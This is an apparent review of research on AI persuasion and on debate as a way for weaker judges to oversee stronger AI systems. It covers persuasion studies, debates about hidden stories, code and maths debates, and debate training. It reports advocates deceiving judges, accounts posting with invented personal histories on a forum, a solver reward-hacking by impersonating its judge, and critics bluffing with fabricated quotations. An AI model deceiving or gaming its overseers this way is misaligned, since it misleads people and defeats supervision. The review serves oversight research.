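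If the AI systems gave any signal comparable to a human expert's tone or confidence, participants hardly picked it up. They had little reason to look for one, though, since nobody asked or paid them to find errors. Mistakes in the automated fact-checking may also have weakened the correlation, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the automated ratings in the 2025 study agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

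More persuasive AI also tends to make more false claims. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but accuracy fell in the conditions that persuaded best. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They also trained a separate model to predict which of several replies would persuade most, and used it to choose the replies of some open-source models. This raised those models' persuasive effect by 2.3 points and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

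The combination of settings that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive had an effect of 15.9 points. In those conversations, the AI made an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. Across all conversations, it made an average of 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. Participants therefore saw an average of roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation under the most persuasive settings, compared with about 0.9 across all conversations.

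Falsehood itself does not seem to have persuaded participants. When the experimenters told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across the whole study, inaccurate claims were not associated with greater persuasion after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Participants did not penalize false claims either. If a developer trained an AI advocate on judgments like these, the training would favour making more claims and would not discourage the errors that come with them.

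### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, about ten months after the first two experiments and five months after the third, Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants about the same policies again. AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The human advocates' effects had also faded, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. The follow-up was not preregistered, but its results fit those of the 2025 study, in which 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

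This decay limits how much a single conversation can change public opinion. It protects a debate judge much less, because the judge usually gives a verdict as soon as the arguments end, when the effect is strongest. A developer who then trains a model on that verdict cannot undo the training when the judge's opinion drifts back.

### From attitudes to verdicts

How many verdicts a 12.9-point shift would change depends on how many people start near the middle. Someone who moves from 20 to 33 still disagrees with the stance, while someone who moves from 45 to 58 has changed sides. Lay judges with no prior opinion about a technical question should start near the middle more often than voters asked about immigration, so the same shift might change more of their verdicts.

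A greater difficulty is that the policy questions had no correct answers, so the experiments show how far an advocate can move people but not whether people are easier to move toward the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) came closer to answering that in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In a setup resembling consultancy, they had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI system that argued either for or against it.

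The AI systems could substantially raise or lower belief in the conspiracy theories, and Costello and colleagues found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and reported more trust in AI than those who heard the case against it. But arguments against the conspiracy produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections reversed the effect of the arguments for it.

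The false side also became much less persuasive when the experimenters told the AI to use only accurate information. In the 2025 study, by contrast, inaccurate claims brought no extra persuasion. The results probably differ because an advocate can find plenty of true facts for either side of a policy dispute, but soon runs out of them when defending a conspiracy theory. In an AI debate, the advocate with the false answer often has the same shortage of true facts. A rule against false statements could therefore help a judge a great deal, if someone can enforce it.

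The advocates in all these conversations also had no opponent. In a debate, an honest opponent could point out false claims that participants missed. Two copies of the same model would also write equally fast, so neither would have the lead that AI had over people. But if each made 37 claims, the judge would face 74, many contradicting each other. A developer could limit the length of each reply, as the constrained condition did, but this would also leave the honest advocate less room to explain. Hackenburg and colleagues measured only how far the limit reduced persuasion, so we don't know whether a limit would make verdicts more accurate.

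Participants also gained nothing by reaching a sound conclusion. They earned about £12 an hour whatever they believed at the end, and they did not know that their partner had instructions to argue for a fixed position. A developer can pay a judge for accuracy and explain that the advocates have assigned answers. This might make the judge more careful, but it would not teach the judge more about the subject.

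### The missing persuasion outside the laboratory

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the political effects we might expect from persuasive AI are largely absent so far. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterm elections. Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. One campaign used AI chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% replied. Of those, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, or at most about 1 in 300 of the voters texted. Covert foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT have also attracted little attention from real people.

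The election results are weak evidence by themselves, because many things influence an election and a late swing to the Democrats could have hidden an effect of the advertisements. Advertisements are also a poor test of conversation, since the 2025 study found a conversation with AI 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message. The low reply rate is more informative because it suggests where persuasion fails. According to Tadepalli, people who join an experiment have volunteered their attention, whereas a canvasser has to win people's attention before they close the door.

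Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also regards attention as the main obstacle. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is useful but far smaller than one might expect, given that the AI costs almost nothing to run.

A field experiment supports this explanation. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first spent eight weeks using a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

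Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a policy question with two possible answers, these effects correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

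A voter can ignore a text message, but a judge deciding between two AI systems has to read what they write and think about it. The judge's situation is therefore closer to the open conversation, which makes the experiment worrying for judges even though it is reassuring about voters. Rand expects the same of jurors, who also have to pay attention, though he told Temple Law that his team had not tested this directly.

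Linch describes a similar case on Reddit, in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for changing minds, and some used invented personal histories to do it. This happened outside a laboratory, but the readers had asked for arguments.

But attention is only part of a judge's situation. The voters in Kalla's open conversation and the participants in both of Hackenburg's studies heard only one side and were not rewarded for being right. Experiments on debate add an opponent and a correct answer.

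## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Experimenters can easily build a debate from a reading test because each question has a known correct answer and other answers that an opponent can defend. Two advocates read a long story and argue for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who has not read the story decides which of them is right. Researchers have reused this design since 2022, varying who argues, how long they argue, and how much of the story the judge can see.

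Most of the questions come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Because the stories are fiction, general knowledge is little help. QuALITY includes answers from people who had unlimited time and from people who had only 45 seconds to look at the text, so experimenters can pick questions that people who skim get wrong but careful readers agree on. They usually keep two of the four options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one.

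### Arguments that added nothing to the quotations

In the first version, judges could see the story but had only 90 seconds per question. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for assigned answers in at most 500 characters, supported by one to three quotations. When a judge chose a writer's answer, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if the answer was correct and 50 cents if it was false. The 194 judges saw the story alone, the story with both sides' quotations, or the story with the quotations and the arguments.

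For about half of the questions, the wrong answer was one that hurried readers often chose and careful readers found the most tempting. Judges got 68.0% of these right with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations added, and 71.7% with both quotations and arguments. The order was the same on the remaining questions, so pointing judges to the relevant passages helped them, but adding arguments about those passages did not.

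The arguments still influenced verdicts. Every ten extra words in an argument raised the share of judges who chose its answer by about 1.2 percentage points, and every extra quotation raised it by 4.2 points. Arguments for the correct answer were no longer than arguments for the false one, so favoring longer arguments did not make judges more accurate. Length may have acted as a peripheral cue. In a later survey, nearly a quarter of the judges who responded said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

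One possible explanation was that the two sides had never replied to each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added a counter-argument to each argument. The judges were the 16 best of 32 from a pilot, had up to five minutes for each verdict, and could abstain. Judges who saw only the quotations were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%, while those who also read the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. When the researchers rewarded abstention more strongly, both groups made fewer errors, but the arguments still did not help. None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant.

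The judges did no better after reading the arguments, and poor writing does not explain this. When the researchers rated a sample of the arguments, the average was above 7 out of 10, and arguments for correct answers scored higher than those for false ones.

### Hiding the story completely

Michael and colleagues withheld the entire story from the judge, who therefore had to depend on the advocates. They recruited 19 people, including 12 from New York University's debate team and six from the research team, who took turns as advocates and judges. An advocate could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted quotations copied exactly from the story, so the judge knew these words were genuine even if the argument around them was false. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop. They saw the two sides' latest speeches only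 when both were ready, because the advocate with the false answer often took longer to write and the delay could have revealed which side that was.

The logarithmic score that each judge received at the end of a session was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge finally placed on the true answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Suppose two judges each continue twice. One makes a confident mistake, placing 95% on the false answer and so only 5% on the true one, and scores log₂(0.05) − 0.10 = −4.42. The other cautiously places 60% on the true answer and scores log₂(0.60) − 0.10 = −0.84. The confident mistake costs as much as five of the cautious answers.

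Under this rule, judges do best on average by reporting what they believe. The penalty for continuing discourages them from prolonging the session until the advocates have revealed most of the story. It is small enough that another round makes up for it by raising the probability on the true answer from 80% to 83%. Judges earned the same hourly pay whatever they scored, but they competed on a leaderboard.

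| | Sessions | Accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, human advocates | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
| Consultancy, human advocate | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
| Debate, GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
| Consultancy, GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

With human advocates, judges were 10 percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy (p = 0.04). Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, against 4.0 for consultancies, and judges needed to see only 3.5% of the story. Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect judge would reach about 92.5% accuracy, because some questions were ambiguous or had a doubtful official answer.

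The judges' scores show that they were sometimes overconfident, which accuracy alone does not measure. A judge who stopped immediately and put 50% on each answer would have scored −1, which is better than the average in every condition except human debate. In the human consultancies, the length penalty explains only about 0.2 of the loss. Before the penalty, a judge who was right 74% of the time and always reported 74% confidence would have averaged −0.83, while the actual judges averaged somewhere near −1.05 because they were too confident in some of their mistakes. Debate reduced this overconfidence but did not eliminate it. Verdicts given with at least 95% confidence after a human debate were right only 88% of the time.

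The difference between human debate and consultancy comes largely from the consultancies in which a person had to defend a false answer. These consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was much worse at deceiving judges, who were right in 87% of the consultancies in which it argued for the false answer, compared with 74% of those in which it argued for the true one. An opponent can add little when judges already reject most false answers. GPT-4 was also a poor opponent, because it quoted less than half as much new material as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

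The experiment was not tightly controlled. The researchers introduced consultancy several months after they started collecting debates, and the mix of participants changed over time. The judges had also argued for false answers themselves, which may have made them better than ordinary lay judges at recognising when someone was struggling to defend one.

### AI advocates and the best of sixteen drafts

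In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues made AI debate work in the same setting. They recruited 30 people through an annotation company, trained them for a week, and kept the 21 who agreed most with the other judges and wrote the best explanations. The advocates were copies of GPT-4 Turbo. Every session lasted three rounds, with the same total word limit for debate and consultancy. The main test produced 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

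Accuracy was 88% with debate and 78% with consultancy. On a separate batch of questions, judges who saw only the question and the two answers got 60% right, somewhat better than chance. Debate brought judges who had read none of the text close to the 89% that people with access to the full text had scored on the hard questions in QuALITY. When Khan and colleagues pooled up to six verdicts on the same question and weighted them by confidence, accuracy after debate rose to 95–98%.

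These judges were also more cautious than the debate students. In debates without judge participation, they reported at least 75% confidence in two-thirds of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right. The judges had received one to two hours of calibration training and could not report more than 95% confidence, which may explain part of the difference.

Khan and colleagues made their advocates more persuasive without retraining them. In each round, an advocate wrote 16 drafts of its argument. A second copy of GPT-4 Turbo, which could not see the story, read each draft beside a placeholder for the opponent's reply and estimated how likely a judge was to choose that side. The advocate then used the draft with the highest estimate. The second copy did not know which answer was true, so it selected drafts only for persuasiveness.

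Khan and colleagues tested whether this helps liars as much as honest advocates. They ran a tournament among 20 versions of their advocates, which used different models and different amounts of selection, with AI models as stand-in judges. The more persuasive a version was overall, the larger its advantage when it argued for the correct answer. When each version then debated a copy of itself, the judges also reached more accurate verdicts with the more persuasive versions.

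The likely reason is that the story contains better evidence for the true answer than for the false one. Suppose that a draft for the true answer has a 10% chance of including a decisive quotation. With one draft, the advocate usually misses it. With 16 independent drafts, the chance that at least one includes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, and a selector looking for the most convincing draft will probably choose that one. The advocate for the false answer has no equivalent passage to find, however many drafts it writes. The stronger advocates also used more and longer quotations that passed the automatic check, which fits this explanation.

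In consultancy, by contrast, selecting more persuasive arguments made the AI judges less accurate, because arguments for false answers improved more than arguments for true ones. A consultant defending a false answer can choose the draft that best avoids the passage that undermines it, and no opponent will quote that passage to the judge. Khan and colleagues also suggest that their models already argued well for true answers, so selection had more room to improve the arguments for false ones.

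The evidence that selection among drafts helps human judges is weaker. Human verdicts were less accurate with two weaker AI advocates than with GPT-4 Turbo, but those advocates differed from it in more than the number of drafts. In Khan and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4 models, human accuracy after debates without judge participation stayed between 86% and 92%, including in an early experiment where the advocates used their first draft. The experiments used different batches of questions, which could hide a modest effect, but people seem to have judged these debates well with or without selection.

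### Where the judges went wrong

Both teams read the sessions that had ended in a wrong verdict and tagged the causes, allowing several for each session.

| Cause, as a share of wrongly judged debates | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The correct side used its evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |
| The correct side did not answer its opponent | 21% | 26% |
| The judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% |
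| A false intuition misled the judge | 29% | 5% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | not possible |
| Rhetoric or style persuaded the judge | 8% | no such category |

Taken at face value, these lists are encouraging because developers can do something about each problem. Judges erred mainly because they weren't paying attention, stopped too soon, or never saw the passage that would have settled the question. Michael and colleagues recommend requiring at least one more round after the first and after any change of mind, and Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at three, partly to prevent debates from ending early. Advocates for the correct answer should also make fewer mistakes as they improve, although advocates for false answers will improve too.

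The 8% figure for rhetoric is less trustworthy. Michael and colleagues' judges got about 24 human debates wrong, so 38% is nine debates, 25% is six and 8% is two. Another 13% were tagged separately because the judge had relied on superficial features of the honest side's style. The tags are also hard to assign from a transcript. A reader who knows the right answer can see that the judge missed a good argument, but not whether the other side's more impressive prose was the reason.

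The most common error in wrongly judged consultancies was the judge's failure to get the key evidence out of a consultant defending a false answer. This happened in 52% of such consultancies in Michael and colleagues' study and 74% in Khan and colleagues'. Khan and colleagues explain that when questioning produces no contrary evidence, the judge can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story resolves this by quoting the missing passage.

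### Why this setting favours the truth

These experiments depend heavily on the quotation check. Khan and colleagues' software searched the story for each quotation, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marked it as verified or unverified. The researchers acknowledge that without such a check, an advocate could invent a version of the story in which the false answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to find out.

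Khan and colleagues also measured how much the quotations helped, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Accuracy fell when advocates argued without quotations and was highest when they could only quote, because any freedom to write prose helped the side with the false answer. This agrees with Parrish and colleagues' first experiment, in which quotations helped people but arguments did not. Of the 16 human judges who answered Khan and colleagues' survey, 81% reported relying mostly on quotations.

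These findings suggest that debate helped mainly by making each side search for evidence the other would have left out. They also help explain why the later studies succeeded and the 2022 ones failed. Michael and colleagues list three differences in their study: judges could not see the story, debates could continue for longer, and judges could ask questions. Questions are probably not the main reason, because Khan and colleagues found the same accuracy whether or not judges could take part. But judges who cannot see the story gain from almost any quotation, because they lack even the evidence they could have found by searching it for 90 seconds.

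The results also depend on what debate is compared with. Parrish and colleagues compared it with showing judges the same quotations without the arguments, which is a demanding test of whether arguing helps. With human judges, the later teams compared debate with consultancy or with no help. Their results show that judges do better with two advocates than with one, but do not show whether people would do as well with only a list of each side's best quotations.

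A verified quotation can still mislead a judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a debate about whether a fictional family is travelling to colonize planets as missionaries or to make money. One advocate quotes a woman's plan to have all the babies they want, and the other quotes a grandfather's boast about a hundred million dollars. A string search can confirm that such lines appear in the story, but the judge still has to decide whether they explain the journey.

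The questions also favour the honest side. Khan and colleagues used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and considered unambiguous. A few lines of text can often settle such a question, whereas a scientific dispute may depend on a literature too large to quote in a debate. The AI advocates' earlier training had discouraged dishonesty, which handicapped them when they defended a false answer, so a model willing to deceive would be a harder test. The advocates sometimes conceded, and Khan and colleagues had to revise their instructions repeatedly to make this rarer.

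Information was also the only thing the judges lacked. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so there was no firm opinion to overcome. A decisive quotation could supply the missing information, but it could not have made up for a lack of skill.

### Later results

These human verdicts date from 2022 to early 2024 and reflect the advocates of that time. Michael and colleagues used student debaters because the students argued better than GPT-4. By 2026, AI systems were changing people's opinions more than champion debaters could, so we can't assume a current model would lie as clumsily as GPT-4 did. The honest side would also have better advocates, and the old accuracy figures don't show which side would gain more.

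Arnesen and colleagues partly addressed this by training advocates to win, rather than only choosing among their drafts. They had a small open model, Llama 3 8B, debate copies of itself about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. In place of human judges, they used a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained on the human verdicts from the two earlier studies. Training the advocates to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants to persuade brought no such gain. The optimistic pattern from the 16-draft experiments therefore held under actual training, at least with a small model and an AI judge.

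Arnesen and colleagues also separated the benefit of hearing both sides from the benefit of rebuttal. They tested what they call double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither advocate has seen the other's argument. This closed most of the accuracy gap between ordinary consultancy and debate. Rebuttal therefore accounted for the smaller part of the benefit, even though the original argument for debate depends on each side exposing the other's lies. But the judge did not become more accurate in double consultancy as the advocates became more skilled, so rebuttal may matter more with stronger advocates.

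The design is still used to develop AI advocates, as in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), but its limits have become clearer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that debate's advantage becomes inconsistent once the judge has the same information as the advocates. Its own experiment and the one in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used judges who already held an opinion instead of neutral ones.

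Liu and colleagues' detective debates were closer to the original design, because their judges had not read the stories either. Liu and colleagues told both advocates to keep to the facts, but could still move verdicts by changing how one side presented its case. Their experiment tested manipulation directly, so it is better evidence about the power of rhetoric than the two debates that Michael and colleagues tagged.

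## Debates on problems the judge cannot solve

In experiments on code, mathematics and logic, the judge sees everything the advocates see but lacks the skill to check the answer. This is closer to the situation that worries researchers in scalable oversight than debates where the advocates have information the judge lacks. Few of these experiments have used human judges.

### Non-programmers judging code

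*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* (Rein, 2024) describes two pilots with five people who had no programming experience but had already judged debates for Khan and colleagues. The judges saw a short Python function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which one the function would produce. They heard a debate or a consultancy and could search the web.

Both wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates concerned a function that took the numbers 8 and 3. As printed, it records the remainder of 8 divided by 3, subtracts 3 from the 8, and repeats until nothing is left. The remainders of 8, 5 and 2 are all 2, so it returns 222. The other option was 22, which is eight in base three. The function closely resembles a standard program for converting numbers to another base, so an advocate could make a plausible case for 22 just by describing what the function seems to be for.

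In each pilot, judges were right in 8 of 10 debates. They were right in all 10 consultancies in the first pilot and 9 of 10 in the second. Judges did worse in debates, but only by three verdicts in twenty, a difference that could easily be chance.

Rein does not count this as evidence against debate. Consultancy is meant to measure how much damage a dishonest advocate can do unopposed, and these advocates did almost none. GPT-4 Turbo defended one false output by appealing to the code's "abstract" and "metaphorical" meaning. Claude 3 Opus, used in the second pilot, refused to help if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched sides. It switched less often on harder questions, but the honest advocate made more mistakes on them. The pilots had neither a competent dishonest advocate nor a reliable honest one, so we can learn little from them about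 stronger advocates.

The judges' explanations are more informative. One judge worked through the code step by step and solved the problem, so the skill gap was sometimes smaller than intended. Another caught a consultant claiming that 14 is less than 5. But a third believed a consultant because it gave the same evidence no matter how the judge phrased the question, which a dishonest consultant can also do.

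Judges rarely used the search engine, and some searched for a variable name, which means nothing outside the function. Rein found this discouraging because an advocate could in principle invent rules for Python if the judge never looks anything up.

### Deferring to a model that is usually right

Earlier results with people had looked better. In a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, people who answered difficult questions while chatting with a language model did better than either unassisted people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues partly credited strategies such as cross-examining the model.

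Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and suggest a simpler explanation. Participants may have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not, which would be enough to make the team better than either member. On factual questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, against 5.6 for those who ended up with the wrong one, and accuracy was highest when people sent none. This pattern does not prove the explanation, since hard questions would produce both longer conversations and more errors even if cross-examination helped.

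Deferring to the model on every question a person cannot answer fails as a method of supervision once the model's abilities surpass the person's. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right 70% of the time on any kind of question. Together they score 30% + (70% × 70%) = 79%, and the person corrects 30% of the model's errors. Now suppose the questions get harder and the model gets better, so that the person knows 2% of the answers and the model is right 95% of the time. Their combined score rises to about 95%, but the person corrects only 2% of the errors. An experimenter who looked only at the score would think supervision had improved. If the model had a reason to deceive people about the questions they could not answer, this strategy would do nothing to stop it.

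Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people answered questions with help from GPT-3.5, and about half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers. Those who did not read the arguments got 69% right, significantly worse than the 75% the model got alone. Those who read them got 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

The second experiment gave people much more time, about 20 minutes to research each question online. The 106 participants, all British freelancers, each answered 48 two-option questions about surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. Before researching each question, they read GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were usually but not always right. Half of the participants also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check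 its answer.

Participants got 74% right without the list and 73% with it. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so people who spent about 16 hours checking them did no better than if they had copied every one.

The research also raised people's confidence in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. One participant explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Judges of consultancies had the same difficulty, because they could not tell whether contrary evidence did not exist or was hidden from them. The lists did not solve this problem, as experts thought that only 39% of GPT-4's suggestions for the questions it had got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

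An opposing advocate might have supplied the missing objection. Recchia and colleagues did not test a full debate, and they say their results should not count against stronger procedures. But the results show that a procedure has to beat simple deference before anyone can credit it with supervising the model.

### AI judges with nothing hidden from them

Most experiments on skill gaps replace human judges with AI models, which are cheaper and faster. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used four AI models as judges on nine tasks. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the advocates.

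Debate beat consultancy throughout. But a consultant who argues for the false answer half of the time can easily leave a judge worse off than with no advice, so Kenton and colleagues also had the judges answer alone. When the advocates could read an article that the judge could not, debate beat answering alone for every judge except the weakest. When nothing was hidden, most of this advantage disappeared:

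- GPT-3.5 did better with debate (p = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference.
- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better alone.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, also did better alone.

Neither adding more rounds nor choosing the most persuasive of four drafts made a significant difference. Stronger advocates also brought less benefit here than Khan and colleagues found in debates about stories. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges were part of the reason, because developers train models to answer questions but rarely to judge arguments.

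Kenton and colleagues also tested advocates that argued for the answer they had picked as correct. In consultancy, judges were about as likely to accept the advocate's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent led judges to reject many more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones, so overall accuracy was about the same when nothing was hidden from the judge. A developer might still prefer debate for training, where approving a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

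### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues changed the opponent's role to that of a critic, which decides whether to agree with an answer proposed by a model of the same strength. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. An earlier attempt by Elasky and Nakasako mostly failed, with debate doing worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Judges tended to endorse plausible arguments when both participants were wrong.

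The later results are better. They use macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. In one setting, a judge that approved everything would have scored 60.8% on accuracy but only 0.378 on macro-F1. The table gives results from *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which added mathematics to the original code and logic problems.

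| Task and models (advocates / judge) | Answer only | Answer and its defence | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic, Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
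| Maths, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

In the top four rows, the judge did clearly better with a critic than with the answer alone, and nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first message. In the bottom four rows, a debate was hardly better than seeing only the answer, and sometimes worse. With gpt-oss in maths, debate beat consultancy 0.746 to 0.682, but only because hearing the one-sided defence had made the judge worse.

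A commenter objected that macro-F1 might favour debate because consultancy makes judges agree too often. Elasky and colleagues replied with ordinary accuracy figures, which were also 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points higher for debate than for consultancy in the top four rows.

In the code and logic experiments, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Only five pairings support this rule, and the pairings where debate helped also used the most capable models, so general ability may explain part of the result. Critics were better at checking answers than at producing them in all of the original pairings, so this difference didn't predict where debate would help.

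### Testimony and pointers

A judge can treat a critique as testimony, accepting or rejecting its conclusion based on how much they trust the critic, but testimony is only as reliable as the critic who gives it. A judge can also treat the critique as a pointer and check the place it identifies, which can help even a judge who does not trust the critic at all.

Elasky and colleagues give an example from a programming contest. The task was to arrange *n* points in a tree, which branches down from a single root, so that the sizes of all the subtrees add up to *s*. A point's subtree consists of the point and everything below it. The proposed program failed to reject some values of *n* and *s* for which no such tree exists. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample cases and approved the program.

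The critic suggested trying *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. The root's subtree contains all three points, and each of the other two subtrees contains at least one, so the sizes add up to at least 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. A total of 3 is impossible, but the program didn't reject it. The judge worked this out and changed its verdict. A patient person who couldn't have written the program could probably follow the same argument if someone explained how the program handles this input.

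In another case, a program gave the wrong output when *n* = 0, and the critic said so. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table that seemed to check this input, but the table relied on a line of code that did not exist. The judge confidently rejected the correct objection, which it could have confirmed by reading the program.

Elasky and colleagues looked for this difference across many transcripts. Where debate helped on code and logic, judges did some checking of their own in at least 91% of the correct debate verdicts reviewed. For gpt-oss-20B on code, the figure was 82% after consultancy but only 31% after debate. The critic seems to have led this judge to summarize arguments instead of checking the code itself.

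The successful judges may also have relied on trust more than these figures suggest. In code debates, Qwen3.5-35B's recall as judge (the share of relevant cases it identified) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics are more often wrong on hard questions, which explains some of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues conclude that much of the gain probably came from "rubber stamping" a critic that was usually right. The high rates of checking don't rule this out, because they cover only correct verdicts, which excludes every case where a wrong critic misled the judge.

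Following a better-informed critic works when the critic is trying to be accurate, as Elasky and colleagues' critics were, but it has the same weakness as deferring to the original model. Having the critic point to a flaw is safer, but someone must be able to locate the flaw, and obfuscated arguments are designed to prevent that.

### Training advocates to win

The advocates in these experiments followed instructions but had not been trained against their judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained advocates against the judge. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge supplies the reward that a person supplies in RLHF. This training risks reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without doing the task better.

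Kenton and colleagues trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style maths problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions and was not itself trained. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In debate training, a critic first argued against the solution and received the remaining share, so if six of the eight votes favoured the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The same model learned both roles. The researchers used the true answers only for measurement.

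Without a critic, the solver's accuracy improved at first and then fell, while its reward kept rising. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60%, almost all did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that human feedback can also reward convincing errors.

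With a critic, the solver did not learn these tricks, and the judge's verdicts stayed closely related to the truth for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the true answers. The gain at the peak is small. It matters more that the accuracy lasted, because a developer who lacks the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

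The judge's reliability still declined, and it declined faster when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its reply to 50 words. When the solver could answer the critic, training under the weakened judge nearly matched the accuracy reached under the normal judge with one critique. The extra turn did not help under the normal judge.

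This seems to conflict with Elasky and colleagues' finding that replies add almost nothing. The results probably differ because their critics were not trained to win. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to bluff against the weakened judge by inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. A reply lets the solver expose a bluff, though the solver also learned to use capital letters and accusations.

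The critic learned the same fault-finding whether it was told to attack or to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, because only attacks earned reward. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues capped critiques at 50 to 150 words, and they think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training without such limits. The cap also makes it harder for an honest critic to explain a subtle error.

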